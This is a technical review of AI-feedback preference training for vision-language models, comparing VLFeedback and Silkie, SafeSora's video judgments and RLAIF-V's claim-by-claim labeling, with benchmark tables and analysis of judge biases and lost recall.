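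Agreement figures for VLFeedback also vary with the method of counting. The 92.3% that Yu and colleagues measured counts ties in the judge's favor.

### What Silkie gained

Li and colleagues tested Silkie on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions with separate scores for perception and cognition. Perception rose from 1439.1 to 1539.6 and cognition from 362.5 to 397.1. MM-Vet rose from 45.7 to 49.9, MathVista from 40.0 to 42.5, and MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, from 35.9 to 37.4. Silkie's scores on MME, MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from the model trained on the first version of the dataset.

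Yu and colleagues tested both models independently, with more attention to hallucination.

| Measure | Qwen-VL-Chat | Silkie |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a false object | 40.4% | 27.1% |
| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination | 61.0% | 54.1% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 32.3% |
| AMBER, accuracy | 81.9% | 82.2% |
| RefoMB, wins against GPT-4V on hallucination | 40.9% | 38.9% |
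| RefoMB, wins against GPT-4V overall | 17.7% | 21.2% |
| MMStar, general ability | 34.5% | 33.6% |

Silkie's answers mention far fewer common objects that aren't in the image, but human graders still found a hallucination in more than half of the answers. The drop on RefoMB is about two of 99 instructions and could easily be due to chance.

Training on less than 20% of VLFeedback hardly changed performance. Between 20% and the full dataset, the MM-Vet score rose from 45.1 to 49.9 with no sign of leveling off. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 1,400 prompts to match the human corrections in *RLHF-V*, the AI labels brought broader gains, improving perception and MM-Vet, but they didn't improve the MMHal-Bench score. The human corrections, which targeted hallucination, reduced it but lowered the MM-Vet score.

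Harmful requests make up less than 3% of the instructions, and training on the full dataset made no significant difference to the model's safety. DPO on only the harmful requests raised its average safety score on RTVLM from 5.71 to 7.19 out of 10. GPT-4V assigned both these scores and the training labels, so part of the improvement may reflect GPT-4V's preferences.

### Learning from a stronger model

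VLFeedback passes on the abilities of a better model, which is why the 2023 paper calls the method "preference distillation". On MHumanEval, GPT-4V's hallucination rate is 15 points lower than Qwen-VL-Chat's before training. Yu and colleagues object that distillation is only a temporary way to close such a gap. Li and colleagues never used a judge weaker than or equal to the policy, so their results do not show whether the method works without a stronger one.

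GPT-4V also wrote some of the answers it scored. If the researchers sampled all twelve models equally, about one pair in six includes a GPT-4V answer. GPT-4V gave its own answers an average score of 4.70, while the next-highest model averaged 3.95. It was probably much better than the other models, but Li and colleagues accept that it may also favor its own style and detailed answers. Silkie could therefore have learned from GPT-4V's writing as well as from its judgment.

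Two comparisons help separate these effects. In the first, the researchers ignored the scores and always marked GPT-4V's answer as better. In the 2023 paper, this raised MME perception by only 20 points and MM-Vet by 0.2, so the scores carried information beyond who wrote each answer. In the 2024 paper, it lowered MME perception to 1210.0, because the policy wrote detailed answers where the test required a yes or no.

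In the second comparison, the researchers trained Qwen-VL-Chat to imitate answers from GPT-4V, the judge. The resulting model scored slightly higher than Silkie on two of the main benchmarks, with 1582.5 on MME perception and 50.7 on MM-Vet. But it did worse than the original model on MathVista and MMMU, where Silkie improved, so preference training gave broader gains.

### Length and style

When a judge gives a whole answer one faithfulness rating, it has to weigh a false detail against everything else in the answer. A pair of answers from VLFeedback shows how this can go wrong. Two models were asked for the main objects in a photograph. One replied in a single sentence that there were a cow and a calf in a barn. The other wrote a rambling paragraph about two cows that also mentioned ear tags and a black-and-white picture.

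GPT-4V recognized that the picture was not black and white, but still gave the long answer 4 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness. It gave the short answer 1 for both because it detected no calf. All the human annotators preferred the short answer and thought the long one contained hallucinations, including the ear tags. Li and colleagues list a possible preference for wordy but inaccurate answers among the limitations of their dataset.

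The evidence on how common this is remains mixed. In *MLLM-Bench* (2023), GPT-4V's preference for longer answers was negligible, and 80.3% of its votes stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. That study used criteria specific to each question, which may have kept the judge focused on content. By contrast, in *Video-Text Dataset Construction from Multi-AI Feedback* (2024), GPT-4o scored answers to questions about videos, and the preferred answers tended to be longer. This does not prove bias, because long answers can be better, but the paper acknowledges that they increase the risk of hallucination. *VaPR* (2025) also reports larger differences in length and style in other preference datasets than in its own edited pairs.

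Li and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of length by training a policy on pairs in which the longest answer always counted as better. That policy's MMHal-Bench score fell from 2.89 to 2.59, while Silkie's rose to 3.02. GPT-4V's labels therefore contain more than a preference for length. Length may still have influenced some of them, and Silkie's answers on MMHal-Bench grew from 22.3 to 27.3 words on average. A fairer test of the judge uses pairs like those in *VL-RewardBench* (2024), where the preferred answers are not systematically longer, so choosing by length gains nothing.

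### Preferences and harm labels in SafeSora

A judge's agreement with people also depends on what the researchers ask it. In *SAFESORA*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o with crowdworkers as judges of videos that AI models had generated from text prompts. They asked which of two videos was more helpful, overall and on four aspects: following the instruction, physical correctness, informativeness and aesthetics. They also asked whether a video, taken together with its prompt, fell into any of 12 categories of harm, such as violence or animal abuse.

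GPT-4o agreed poorly with the crowdworkers on preferences but well on harm labels. The researchers had no efficient way to give it whole videos, so they showed it the still frames that differed most from the previous frame. Agreement was especially low on informativeness, which depends on movement. A single frame is often enough to recognize violence, which may be why the harm labels were easier.

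As GPT-4o received more frames, its agreement on preferences moved toward 50%, the level of random guessing. It apparently could not combine the frames into a reliable impression of the video. Frames do contain some useful information. In *VideoScore2* (2025), two models that score single images picked the better video in 58.6% and 67.9% of pairs without ties when their scores were averaged across sampled frames.

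The contrast between the two questions comes partly from their different baseline rates of agreement. Crowdworkers found no harm in 76.29% of SafeSora's videos. On a sample with that mix, a judge that called every video harmless would agree with them about three-quarters of the time, while a judge that guessed at preferences would agree half the time.

Dai and colleagues also trained models on the crowdworkers' own labels, and these models too were less accurate on preferences than on harm labels. They agreed with people on 65.29% of helpfulness preferences, 72.41% of preferences about which video was safer, and 82.94% of harm labels. The models saw only eight frames per video, so missing motion may have lowered their accuracy too. Still, GPT-4o's weaknesses are unlikely to be the only reason it agreed poorly with people on helpfulness.

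High agreement on harm labels therefore does not mean that a judge can rank answers by safety or quality. In VLFeedback, the volunteers and GPT-4V compared overall quality even for the harmful requests, and they agreed less on these than on ordinary requests.

### Newer judges

Newer judges of generated video often have special training or more specific instructions. *VA-Judger* (2026) describes a model that takes two clips with sound, scores each from 1 to 10 on five aspects and adds up the scores. This resembles VLFeedback's method, but the model was trained on human preferences. *FIRM-Video* (2026) uses checklists to produce training labels, so that the judge checks particular points before it gives a score.

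Judges given detailed instructions are still more reliable on some subjects than others. The judge in *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) had a separate rubric for each category of video, but its agreement with the majority of three human raters was lowest for procedural knowledge.

Researchers also still rely on people where motion matters. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) had 40 trained annotators compare videos by motion quality, which produced 84,597 preference pairs. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) had 15 annotators rate videos on reasoning, consistency over time and aesthetics, and used a weighted average of their ratings to determine about 6,000 pairs for testing judges. So combining aspects into one score is still common even when people provide the ratings.

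*IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine video reward models on pairs in which one video was worse in a known way. People scored higher than the best model on every test. When one video came from a weaker generator, for example, people were right 98% of the time and the best model 89.6%. But human raters agreed with each other only 59.4% of the time when comparing three similar generators after training. Under the assumptions made above for VLFeedback's volunteers, even a perfect judge would agree with a single rater on such a question only about 72% of the time.

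## RLAIF-V: labels built from yes-or-no checks of single claims

RLAIF-V replaces VLFeedback's single faithfulness rating with many small checks. A language model splits each answer into claims that each state one fact, and a VLM judge answers a yes-or-no question about each claim. The answer with fewer rejected claims is preferred. The method dates from 2024, and the paper appeared in 2025 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

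Yu and colleagues wanted usable labels from open models, which were too weak to rate whole answers well. In one setting, the policy was LLaVA 1.5 7B and the judge was LLaVA-NeXT 34B, a larger and newer open VLM. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), which describes a related method, notes this reliance on a more advanced judge. In the other setting, however, the open VLM OmniLMM 12B was both policy and judge.

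### Sampling under identical conditions

A preference label shows which of two answers is better but not why, so the policy can learn from any difference between them. If different models wrote the two answers, the most obvious difference may be style. In RLAIF-V, the policy therefore generates all the answers from the same image and question, with the same sampling settings and only the random seed changed. The answers then tend to share a style and differ mainly in their claims. The paper calls this a "deconfounded" strategy. *MiniCPM-V* (2024), a report on a series of small open VLMs trained partly with RLAIF-V, describes generating ten answers per question.

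The evidence for this strategy is the experiment described earlier, in which training on human-written preferred answers made the policy hallucinate more. When the policy learned from the original *RLHF-V* pairs, in which people had corrected other models' answers, it did slightly worse still, naming a false object in 28.5% of its descriptions.

Besides style, another reason may be that the policy would rarely produce the human-written answers itself, so they are less informative about its mistakes. None of the answers in the *RLHF-V* data came from LLaVA 1.5 7B. About two-thirds came from two other VLMs, Muffin and LLaVA 1.0. Yu and colleagues compared the models' scores on eight types of question in MMHal-Bench and found almost no correlation between LLaVA 1.5 and either of these two (−0.09 and −0.08). With only eight scores per model, this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with models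 hallucinating about different things.

Sampling from one policy also means that training can only discourage errors the policy sometimes avoids. If all ten answers make the same false claim, that claim lowers every score equally and doesn't affect which answer is preferred.

### From an answer to a list of questions

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, splits each answer into claims using only text. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples collected from the 70-billion-parameter version. This took less than two hours on eight GPUs, and the small model needs much less compute than the large one to process thousands of answers.

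The model receives the question and the answer, with instructions to rewrite the facts as self-contained sentences and leave out opinions and subjective statements. For example, "It is parked at the side of the road" becomes "The motorcycle is parked at the side of the road", because the judge sees each claim without the rest of the answer. If the model misses a false statement at this stage, the judge never checks it.

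A second prompt turns each claim into a question. In the paper's example, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The model must not add anything or change the tense, and it must keep any negative words.

Negative claims could be mislabeled. "No one is riding the motorcycle" becomes "Is no one riding the motorcycle?", and the reply "No" might mean that the claim is false or that there is no rider. If the judge means the second, its answer would count against a true claim.

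### Scoring the claims

The judge receives the image and one question at a time. The program records $p_{\text{yes}}$, the probability that the judge answers "Yes" or "yes", and $p_{\text{no}}$, the probability that it answers "No" or "no". It counts a claim as rejected when $p_{\text{no}}>p_{\text{yes}}$. If $n_{\text{rej}}$ is the number of rejected claims in an answer $y$, the answer's score is

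$$S(y)=-n_{\text{rej}}$$

The best possible score is zero. The score does not depend on how confident the judge was, so a claim rejected by 0.51 to 0.49 lowers the score as much as one rejected by 0.99 to 0.01.

Suppose the policy describes the parked motorcycle twice. The answers and probabilities here are invented.

- Answer A: "A red motorcycle is parked at the side of the road, with a helmet on its seat. Two cars are behind it, and there is a brick wall beside the road."
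- Answer B: "A red motorcycle is parked at the side of the road, with two cars behind it. A woman wearing a helmet is sitting on it. It is a peaceful scene."

Each answer yields five claims. The remark about a peaceful scene is an opinion, so the language model leaves it out.

| Question for the judge | Answer | Yes | No | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the motorcycle red? | A and B | 0.93 | 0.05 | Accepted |
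| Is the motorcycle parked at the side of the road? | A and B | 0.95 | 0.03 | Accepted |
| Are there two cars behind the motorcycle? | A and B | 0.41 | 0.55 | Rejected |
| Is there a helmet on the seat of the motorcycle? | A | 0.62 | 0.34 | Accepted |
| Is there a brick wall beside the road? | A | 0.81 | 0.15 | Accepted |
| Is a woman sitting on the motorcycle? | B | 0.08 | 0.90 | Rejected |
| Is the woman wearing a helmet? | B | 0.24 | 0.69 | Rejected |

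The judge rejects one claim in answer A and three in answer B, so A scores −1 and B scores −3. Answer A becomes $y_w$ and answer B becomes $y_l$ in the DPO loss.

If there really are two cars behind the motorcycle, the judge is wrong, but the error doesn't affect the ranking because both answers contain the claim. An error on a claim found in only one answer can change the ranking, especially when the scores are only one point apart.

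### Choosing the pairs

Ten answers to one question form 45 pairs. Any two answers with different scores can become a preference pair, but Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per question, chosen at random, to save training time, and report only a small loss in performance. Because the choice is random, a pair with scores of −1 and −2 is as likely to be kept as one with scores of 0 and −6, and DPO treats the two labels alike.

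Scoring answers by their number of errors favors short answers. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims has two false claims on average and an answer with ten has one. Without a correction, the policy could learn to give shorter answers. The researchers therefore drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, so that the average difference in length between preferred and rejected answers is less than one word.

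The filter balances average length, so the answers in a single pair can still differ in length. It also counts words instead of claims, so a wordy answer that states four facts can count as the same length as a dense one that states eight.

### Why count errors instead of taking a percentage?

Dividing the number of rejected claims by the total number of claims would seem fairer to long answers. Yu and colleagues tried both rules.

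| | Number of rejected claims | Percentage of rejected claims |
|---|---|---|
| Human agreement with the pairs | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Object HalBench, answers with a false object | 13.3% | 27.1% |
| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination | 41.8% | 53.4% |
| AMBER, accuracy | 79.9% | 78.1% |

The agreement figures alone are not conclusive, because they could come from a sample of only 30 pairs, with 29 accepted under one rule and 25 under the other. But the policy trained with the count also hallucinated much less, which strengthens the case for counting.

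A likely reason is that a percentage lets true claims make up for false ones. If the judge rejects one of two claims in a short answer and two of ten in a long one, the short answer scores higher by count (−1 against −2), but the long one scores higher by percentage (20% rejected against 50%). Adding obvious facts, such as that the motorcycle has two wheels, could also improve an answer's percentage without removing any errors. VLFeedback's average had a similar weakness, because a high rating for helpfulness could outweigh false statements.

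### What the count leaves out

The score counts only errors, so an answer gets no credit for mentioning something important. An answer that names only the motorcycle can get the best score, zero, and so can one that lists true facts without answering the question. A reply such as "I am not sure" would also score zero, because it makes no claims about the image. Sampling answers from the policy limits this problem, since training can reward such answers only if the policy produces them.

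Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured omissions in the public RLAIF-V 7B model. On 500 photographs, the share of object mentions that were false fell from 14.4% in the original LLaVA 1.5 7B to 3.4% after RLAIF-V training. But recall, the share of annotated objects that the model mentioned, also fell, from 80.5% to 68.4%, and the average number of different kinds of object per description fell from 3.2 to 2.2. The descriptions stayed about the same length, averaging 90 words before training and 93 after.

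To find out how much of the improvement came from naming fewer things, Lee made the original model stop writing earlier, until its recall matched the trained model's. Stopping earlier reproduced 61% of the reduction in false mentions, and 58% on another 500 photographs. The trained model was still better by 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points at equal recall, so training had done more than make it name fewer things. On AMBER's description task, where RLAIF-V had lowered recall by less than two points, early stopping reproduced only 20% of the gain.

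Lee tried to make the trained model write more by discouraging it from stopping. This recovered only 2% of the lost recall on the photographs before too many descriptions reached the length limit, and nearly all the added mentions were of kinds of object the model had already named. The original model's descriptions of the same images named 47% of the kinds of object that the trained model had missed.

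These results are what one would expect from a score that penalizes errors but ignores omissions, with a filter that controls only the number of words. They don't prove that the scoring rule is the cause, because three other models trained from LLaVA 1.5 7B with different preference methods also lost recall, two of them more than RLAIF-V did. All the tests used one prompt and one base model. Other methods that check single claims also reward completeness to prevent such losses.

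The count also weights all errors equally. Inventing a rider lowers the score by one point, and so does giving the wrong color for a distant car. For a blind user who wants to know whether a road is clear, a false claim about an approaching vehicle matters far more than several about the scenery.

Because the language model leaves out opinions, the score does not cover advice, tone or the quality of a story. For example, an answer could correctly describe a badly damaged ladder and then recommend it for the job. The judge might accept every factual claim without ever receiving the recommendation.

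Some claims also make sense only in combination. In answer B, the claim about the woman's helmet depends on the claim that there is a woman, so inventing one person loses the answer two points. If the judge assumes she exists and looks for a helmet, it might even accept the second claim. Reasoning is also hard to check one claim at a time. Suppose a shop sign gives the closing time as 6:00 and a clock shows 5:30, and an answer reports both correctly but concludes from them that the shop has closed. The checks on the sign and the clock find no error. The conclusion may become a separate claim, but the judge then has to decide whether the shop is closed without seeing the reasoning behind it.

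### Four rounds of training

Each round starts with 4,000 instructions from sources that include everyday photographs, film stills, landmarks and questions about text in images. The policy trains on each round's pairs for four epochs (passes through the data). With at most two pairs per instruction, four rounds produce no more than 32,000 pairs, less than a tenth of the number in VLFeedback.

Only the policy changes between rounds. Even when OmniLMM 12B serves as both policy and judge, the judge is the version from before training, so it doesn't improve with the policy. If the judge can't recognize a kind of object, that remains a problem in every round.

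The many small checks take time. For the 7B policy, Yu and colleagues needed 48 hours on eight GPUs to collect the data and six hours to train. For the 12B policy, they needed 50 hours to collect the data and eight to train.

### The trained model as a scorer

Yu and colleagues also use the trained policy to help choose among its own answers through best-of-N selection. They score each answer by the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to that under the reference model. DPO ties this ratio to the answer's reward. If training made an answer more likely, the answer resembles those that the judge preferred.

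A model writes an answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum over these tokens, so an answer's length affects its total. The researchers divide by the number of tokens, $T$:

$$r_{\text{norm}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

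Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The other symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss. The formula again omits $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the scores can only rank answers to the same question.

Suppose a short answer has 20 tokens with an average log-ratio of −0.05, and a long one has 60 tokens with an average of −0.03. With $\beta=0.1$, the total scores are −0.10 and −0.18, so the short answer scores higher. Dividing by length gives −0.005 and −0.003, so the long answer then scores higher.

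Normalization replaced a preference for short answers with a weaker preference for long ones. In one test, the trained 12B model scored 64 answers per question from LLaVA 1.5 7B. The answers chosen by the total score were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples, while those chosen by the normalized score were 3.9 words longer.

The selection score covers the whole answer, without repeating the claim checks, and reflects whatever the policy learned from the judge, including any mistakes. Selection avoids running the judge for each new question, but the model must write many answers to deliver one. The main experiments used 32 answers for the 7B model and 16 for the 12B model, so results with selection are not directly comparable with those of a model that writes a single answer. The paper reports results with and without selection, which lowered the 7B model's answer-level hallucination rate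 on Object HalBench from 10.5% to 6.8%.

### Use in later MiniCPM-V models

The MiniCPM-V developers adopted RLAIF-V in 2024 and were still using it in 2026. *MiniCPM-V* describes it as the final training stage, with OmniLMM 12B as the judge for MiniCPM-V 2.0 and a 34B version of LLaVA-NeXT for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The dataset had only 6,000 preference pairs from 3,000 images.

The report compares MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 with and without this stage. RLAIF-V reduced the answer-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 13.1% to 10.3% and the mention-level rate from 6.4% to 5.0%. The average over 11 general benchmarks rose from 64.5 to 65.1, although a few scores fell slightly. Accuracy about objects improved much less than it did for LLaVA 1.5 7B, which started with a hallucination rate of 54.5%.

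Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, extended the method to video. They again split answers into claims, preferred answers with fewer factual errors and trained with DPO. They also used the claim checks to screen long written-out reasoning before training on it. The model named a false object in 9.3% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, while four other open models ranged from 11.3% to 17.0%. The team credits RLAIF-V for the low rate, but the models also differ in architecture and training data, and MiniCPM-V 4.5 was tested in reasoning mode, while three of the other four were not.

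*MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes a model that can watch, listen and speak at the same time. Its developers applied RLAIF-V last, after reinforcement learning for reasoning and instruction following. According to the report, training on still images also reduced hallucinations when the model responded to a live stream. The report's live-video benchmark doesn't test that claim directly, because it measures how often the model's responses beat a competitor's.

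These reports show that the method works as one stage in training a modern VLM. They are not independent confirmation, because RLAIF-V and MiniCPM-V 4.5 share several authors, including their first author.

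## RLAIF-V: what the experiments show about weaker judges

Yu and colleagues tested whether weak judges do better with single claims. They had three open models judge answers both claim by claim and with one score for the whole answer. The policy was LLaVA 1.5 7B throughout. Before training, it named an object that wasn't in the image in about 54% of its descriptions on Object HalBench and classified 73.5% of AMBER's statements correctly. The table shows the same measures after training.

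| Judge | False object, whole answers scored | False object, claims checked | AMBER accuracy, whole answers scored | AMBER accuracy, claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 48.4% | 39.5% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 46.7% | 33.0% | 57.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 58.4% | 20.6% | 74.5% | 80.5% |

Claim checks produced a better policy than whole-answer scores with every judge. The 7B model was more useful as a claim checker than the 34B model was as a scorer of whole answers. Training on the 34B model's whole-answer scores made hallucination more common. With the two smaller judges, whole-answer scores slightly reduced false objects, but the policy's accuracy on AMBER fell by 16 to 19 points.

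The experiment does not isolate the effect of splitting an answer, because the two methods also measure different things. In the whole-answer version, the judge rated hallucination and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. On the hallucination scale, an answer earned one point for naming only objects in the image, one for correct attributes and positions, and one for correct relations. An answer therefore lost one point whether it contained one invented object or six. A judge that counted the errors in the whole answer might have done better.

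### How far to trust the agreement figures

Human checkers also preferred the labels from claim checks. The revised version of the paper gives these agreement rates, in which ties count as agreement:

| Source of the labels | Human agreement | 95% interval if the sample was 30 pairs | Descriptions with a false object after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checks by the 34B judge | 96.7% | 83–99% | 20.6% |
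| Claim checks by the 12B judge | 90.0% | 74–97% | 33.0% |
| Whole answers scored by an open judge | 66.7% | 49–81% | 46.7–58.4%, depending on the judge |
| VLFeedback, scored by GPT-4V | 92.3% | | 37.9% |

Yu and colleagues do not state how many pairs the checkers saw. Three of the percentages match 29, 27 and 20 accepted labels out of 30, but 92.3% would require a different sample size. If the sample was 30, the gap between 29 and 20 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 29 and 27 easily could be.

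The policies trained with the 34B and 12B judges differ much more clearly than the judges' agreement rates do. One reason could be that these rates leave out answers that the 12B judge scored equally because it overlooked an error.

A 2024 preprint of the paper reports much lower agreement with human judgments. In the experiment that compared scoring rules, agreement was 70.0% for counting rejected claims and 58.0% for taking a percentage, compared with 96.7% and 83.3% in the revised paper. The trained policies have identical results in both versions, so the labels were probably the same and the method of checking them changed. Counting ties as agreement would raise the figures in this way. If that explains the whole increase, people saw no difference in about 27% of the pairs, and random labels would reach about 63% agreement, so the 66.7% for whole-answer scores would be close to chance.

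The preprint also tested a third rule, which averages the judge's probability of "yes" over all the claims in an answer. Its agreement was 69.0%, almost the same as for counting. But the policy trained with averaging hallucinated in 50.0% of its answers on MHumanEval, compared with 41.8% for the policy trained with counting. On AMBER, the averaging policy did slightly better, at 81.9% against 79.9%.

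### A policy that hallucinates less than its judge

After the full four rounds with the 34B judge, LLaVA 1.5 7B named a false object in 10.5% of its descriptions, down from 54.5%. The judge itself did so in 12.6%. The preprint reports a slightly larger improvement and compares the models on more measures:

| Measure, 2024 preprint | LLaVA 1.5 7B | After training | Its judge (34B) | OmniLMM 12B | After training, judged by itself | GPT-4V |
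|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a false object | 53.6% | 8.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination | 65.1% | 37.7% | 53.4% | 50.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 51.0% | 29.2% | 34.4% | 36.5% | 29.2% | 28.1% |
| AMBER, accuracy | 73.5% | 76.8% | 81.4% | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| RefoMB, wins on hallucination | 30.8% | 47.5% | 44.4% | 48.0% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
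| RefoMB, wins overall | 12.1% | 20.7% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 59.7 | 64.9 | 77.7 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 93.1 |
| MMStar | 33.3% | 35.4% | 51.6% | 39.7% | 40.9% | 50.4% |

The trained 7B model scores better than its judge on benchmarks that count false statements in free-form answers, but the judge still scores better on those that measure whether answers are correct or useful. On MMStar, which tests general visual ability, the judge leads by 16 points.

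A policy can hallucinate less than its judge because the judge may make a claim when describing an image but reject the same claim when asked about it directly. The policy only has to stop making the kinds of claim that the judge rejects, which doesn't require interpreting images better than the judge does.

Part of the improvement also comes from naming fewer objects, as the lower recall of the public 7B model showed. Lee scored the kinds of object in each description using F1, which combines precision and recall and so penalizes omissions as well as inventions. The score rose from 76.9 to 78.7 on the first set of photographs (95% interval for the change: −0.01 to 4.0) and by 0.5 points on the second. Neither gain was statistically significant.

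Lee then tried to restore the missing objects. If the original model confidently named a kind of object that the trained model had left out, a program added a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." This raised recall on the second set to 79.2%, close to the original model's 80.1%. Of the distinct objects in the restored descriptions, 21.6% were false, compared with 26.9% for the original model. This difference of about five points is much smaller than the drop from 26.4% to 7.4% that Lee measured on the first set before restoring anything. The smaller difference may understate the effect of training, because only 44.8% of the added objects were correct.

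### When the model judges itself

OmniLMM 12B checked claims from its own answers, without a stronger model as judge. After training, the share of its descriptions that contained a false object still fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. In the preprint, it fell from 12.2% to 3.3%. Although the starting rates differ, the share fell by roughly three-quarters in both versions.

Self-judging can correct only the errors that a model detects when asked about them directly, so a model that answers such questions less accurately gains less from its own feedback. In the comparison of judges, LLaVA 1.5 7B also improved when trained on its own verdicts, but its hallucination rate fell only to 39.5%.

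The paper's title claims "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness". For OmniLMM, the claim holds on most of the hallucination measures, except MMHal-Bench, where its hallucination rate of 29.2% is one answer worse than GPT-4V's 28.1%. Training accounts for only part of the lead, since OmniLMM was more accurate than GPT-4V on AMBER even before training. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so beating it is weak evidence of how models trained with this method compare with current ones.

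OmniLMM remained less helpful than GPT-4V. On RefoMB, where a 50% win rate would mean parity, its overall win rate was about 28% in the revised paper. In the preprint, it was 32.8% on the development set and 29.7% on the test set.

Two examples from the paper show how a model can be more accurate but less helpful than another. When asked what a short program would print, GPT-4V and the trained OmniLMM both gave the correct output, but GPT-4V added that a line was missing a semicolon, though it had just quoted that line with the semicolon. The other example used a composite image of a room before and after renovation. GPT-4V listed the colors of the wall panels, the floor, a mirror and a plant. The trained OmniLMM mentioned whites, beiges and colorful artwork, and did not recognize that there were two pictures.

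### Gains by skill

RefoMB's test set allows a rough comparison of the models' skills. The table shows the preprint's figures for how often each model beat GPT-4V on hallucination, before and after training.

| Skill | Instructions | LLaVA 1.5 7B, 34B judge | OmniLMM 12B, judged by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception | 61 | 54.1% → 59.8% | 51.6% → 72.1% |
| Coarse perception | 50 | 36.0% → 49.0% | 54.0% → 59.0% |
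| Creative writing | 33 | 27.3% → 42.4% | 45.5% → 51.5% |
| Reading text (OCR) | 28 | 32.1% → 32.1% | 35.7% → 41.1% |
| Reasoning about relations | 38 | 34.2% → 34.2% | 53.9% → 53.9% |
| Reasoning about attributes | 32 | 42.2% → 40.6% | 46.9% → 56.2% |
| Logical reasoning | 8 | 0.0% → 31.2% | 18.8% → 31.2% |
| Reasoning about time | 11 | 36.4% → 45.5% | 54.5% → 63.6% |
| All | 261 | 38.1% → 45.0% | 48.5% → 57.5% |

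In the revised paper, by contrast, OmniLMM's score for reading text fell from 33.9% to 32.1%, while its score for reasoning about relations rose from 35.5% to 56.6%. One possible explanation is that OmniLMM, as the judge, cannot tell which answer quotes a sign correctly if it cannot read the sign, so training on its verdicts does not teach it to read.

The numbers are too small to establish this. The percentages imply that a tie counts as half a win, so the score for reading text fell from 9.5 wins to 9 out of 28. In the preprint, the same score rose from 10 wins to 11.5. For relations, the trained model's scores are similar in the two versions, at 20.5 and 21.5 wins out of 38, but the untrained model has 20.5 wins in the preprint and 13.5 in the revised paper. The large gain in the revised paper therefore comes mostly from a lower starting score.

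Better labels might also do little to improve how well a model reads text in images. *VaPR* left questions about such text out of its preference data because earlier work had linked reading ability to image resolution and fine-grained perception. If an image is too blurred for the policy to make out the letters, the policy will rarely produce a correct answer for any judge to prefer.

### Where the answers come from

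How well training worked depended on the source of the preferred answers as well as the quality of the labels. Replacing the preferred answers in the pairs with human-written ones increased hallucination on Object HalBench and lowered accuracy on AMBER to 73.3%, compared with 80.1% when the policy's own answers were used. LLaVA 1.5 7B scored 73.5% on AMBER before preference training, so the more precise labels brought no improvement on that test.

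Yu and colleagues attribute the better result to answers that share a style, though answers sampled from the same model can still look quite different. *VaPR* counted the words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer in each RLAIF-V pair into the other. The average was 62, compared with 6 for *VaPR*'s own pairs, which an AI editor had made by changing a few words. The two answers in an RLAIF-V pair also differed in length by an average of 15 tokens.

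*VaPR* treats such differences as noise that a policy can exploit. In RLAIF-V, though, the differences in length almost cancel out across the dataset. The preferred answer is longer in 45% of pairs, by an average of 17 tokens, and shorter in 55%, by an average of 14. Sampling from one model and filtering by length together keep the preferred answer from being consistently longer or shorter, although the answers in a pair still differ.

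A policy can learn from answers that another model wrote. Yu and colleagues used the pairs from OmniLMM's first round to train LLaVA 1.5 7B, LLaVA 1.5 13B and two MiniCPM-V models. Hallucination fell in these models too, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM. The larger drops may be partly because the LLaVA models had more errors to remove. Having both answers in a pair come from the same model may matter more than having them come from the policy.

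With OmniLMM as the policy, Yu and colleagues compared ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs with repeated rounds of training on new answers. Gains from the fixed set soon leveled off, while training on new answers in each round kept reducing hallucination and raising the overall win rate on RefoMB. Adding the human corrections from *RLHF-V*, or pairs that another project had built by fixed rules, reduced hallucination further, so AI labels from a weak judge did not make other sources of preferences redundant.

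With best-of-N selection after training, the 7B model had a hallucination rate of 6.8% on Object HalBench, about half that of the judge that labeled its training data.

### Independent tests of the 7B model

Other researchers have tested the public RLAIF-V 7B model on tasks the original paper did not cover. In *VaPR*, the model scored higher than LLaVA 1.5 7B on four of ten benchmarks and lower on the other six.

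| Benchmark | LLaVA 1.5 7B | RLAIF-V 7B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild, open-ended questions | 64.8 | 73.1 |
| MMStar, general visual ability | 32.6 | 33.7 |
| MathVista, visual mathematics | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| NaturalBench, adversarial questions | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| SEED-Bench, perception and reasoning | 66.2 | 65.8 |
| MMMU, college-level knowledge | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| MM-Vet, perception and reasoning | 30.9 | 29.3 |
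| CV-Bench, counting and spatial reasoning | 62.1 | 59.8 |
| ConTextual, open-ended questions | 16.8 | 14.1 |
| POPE, yes-or-no questions about objects | 85.9 | 78.9 |

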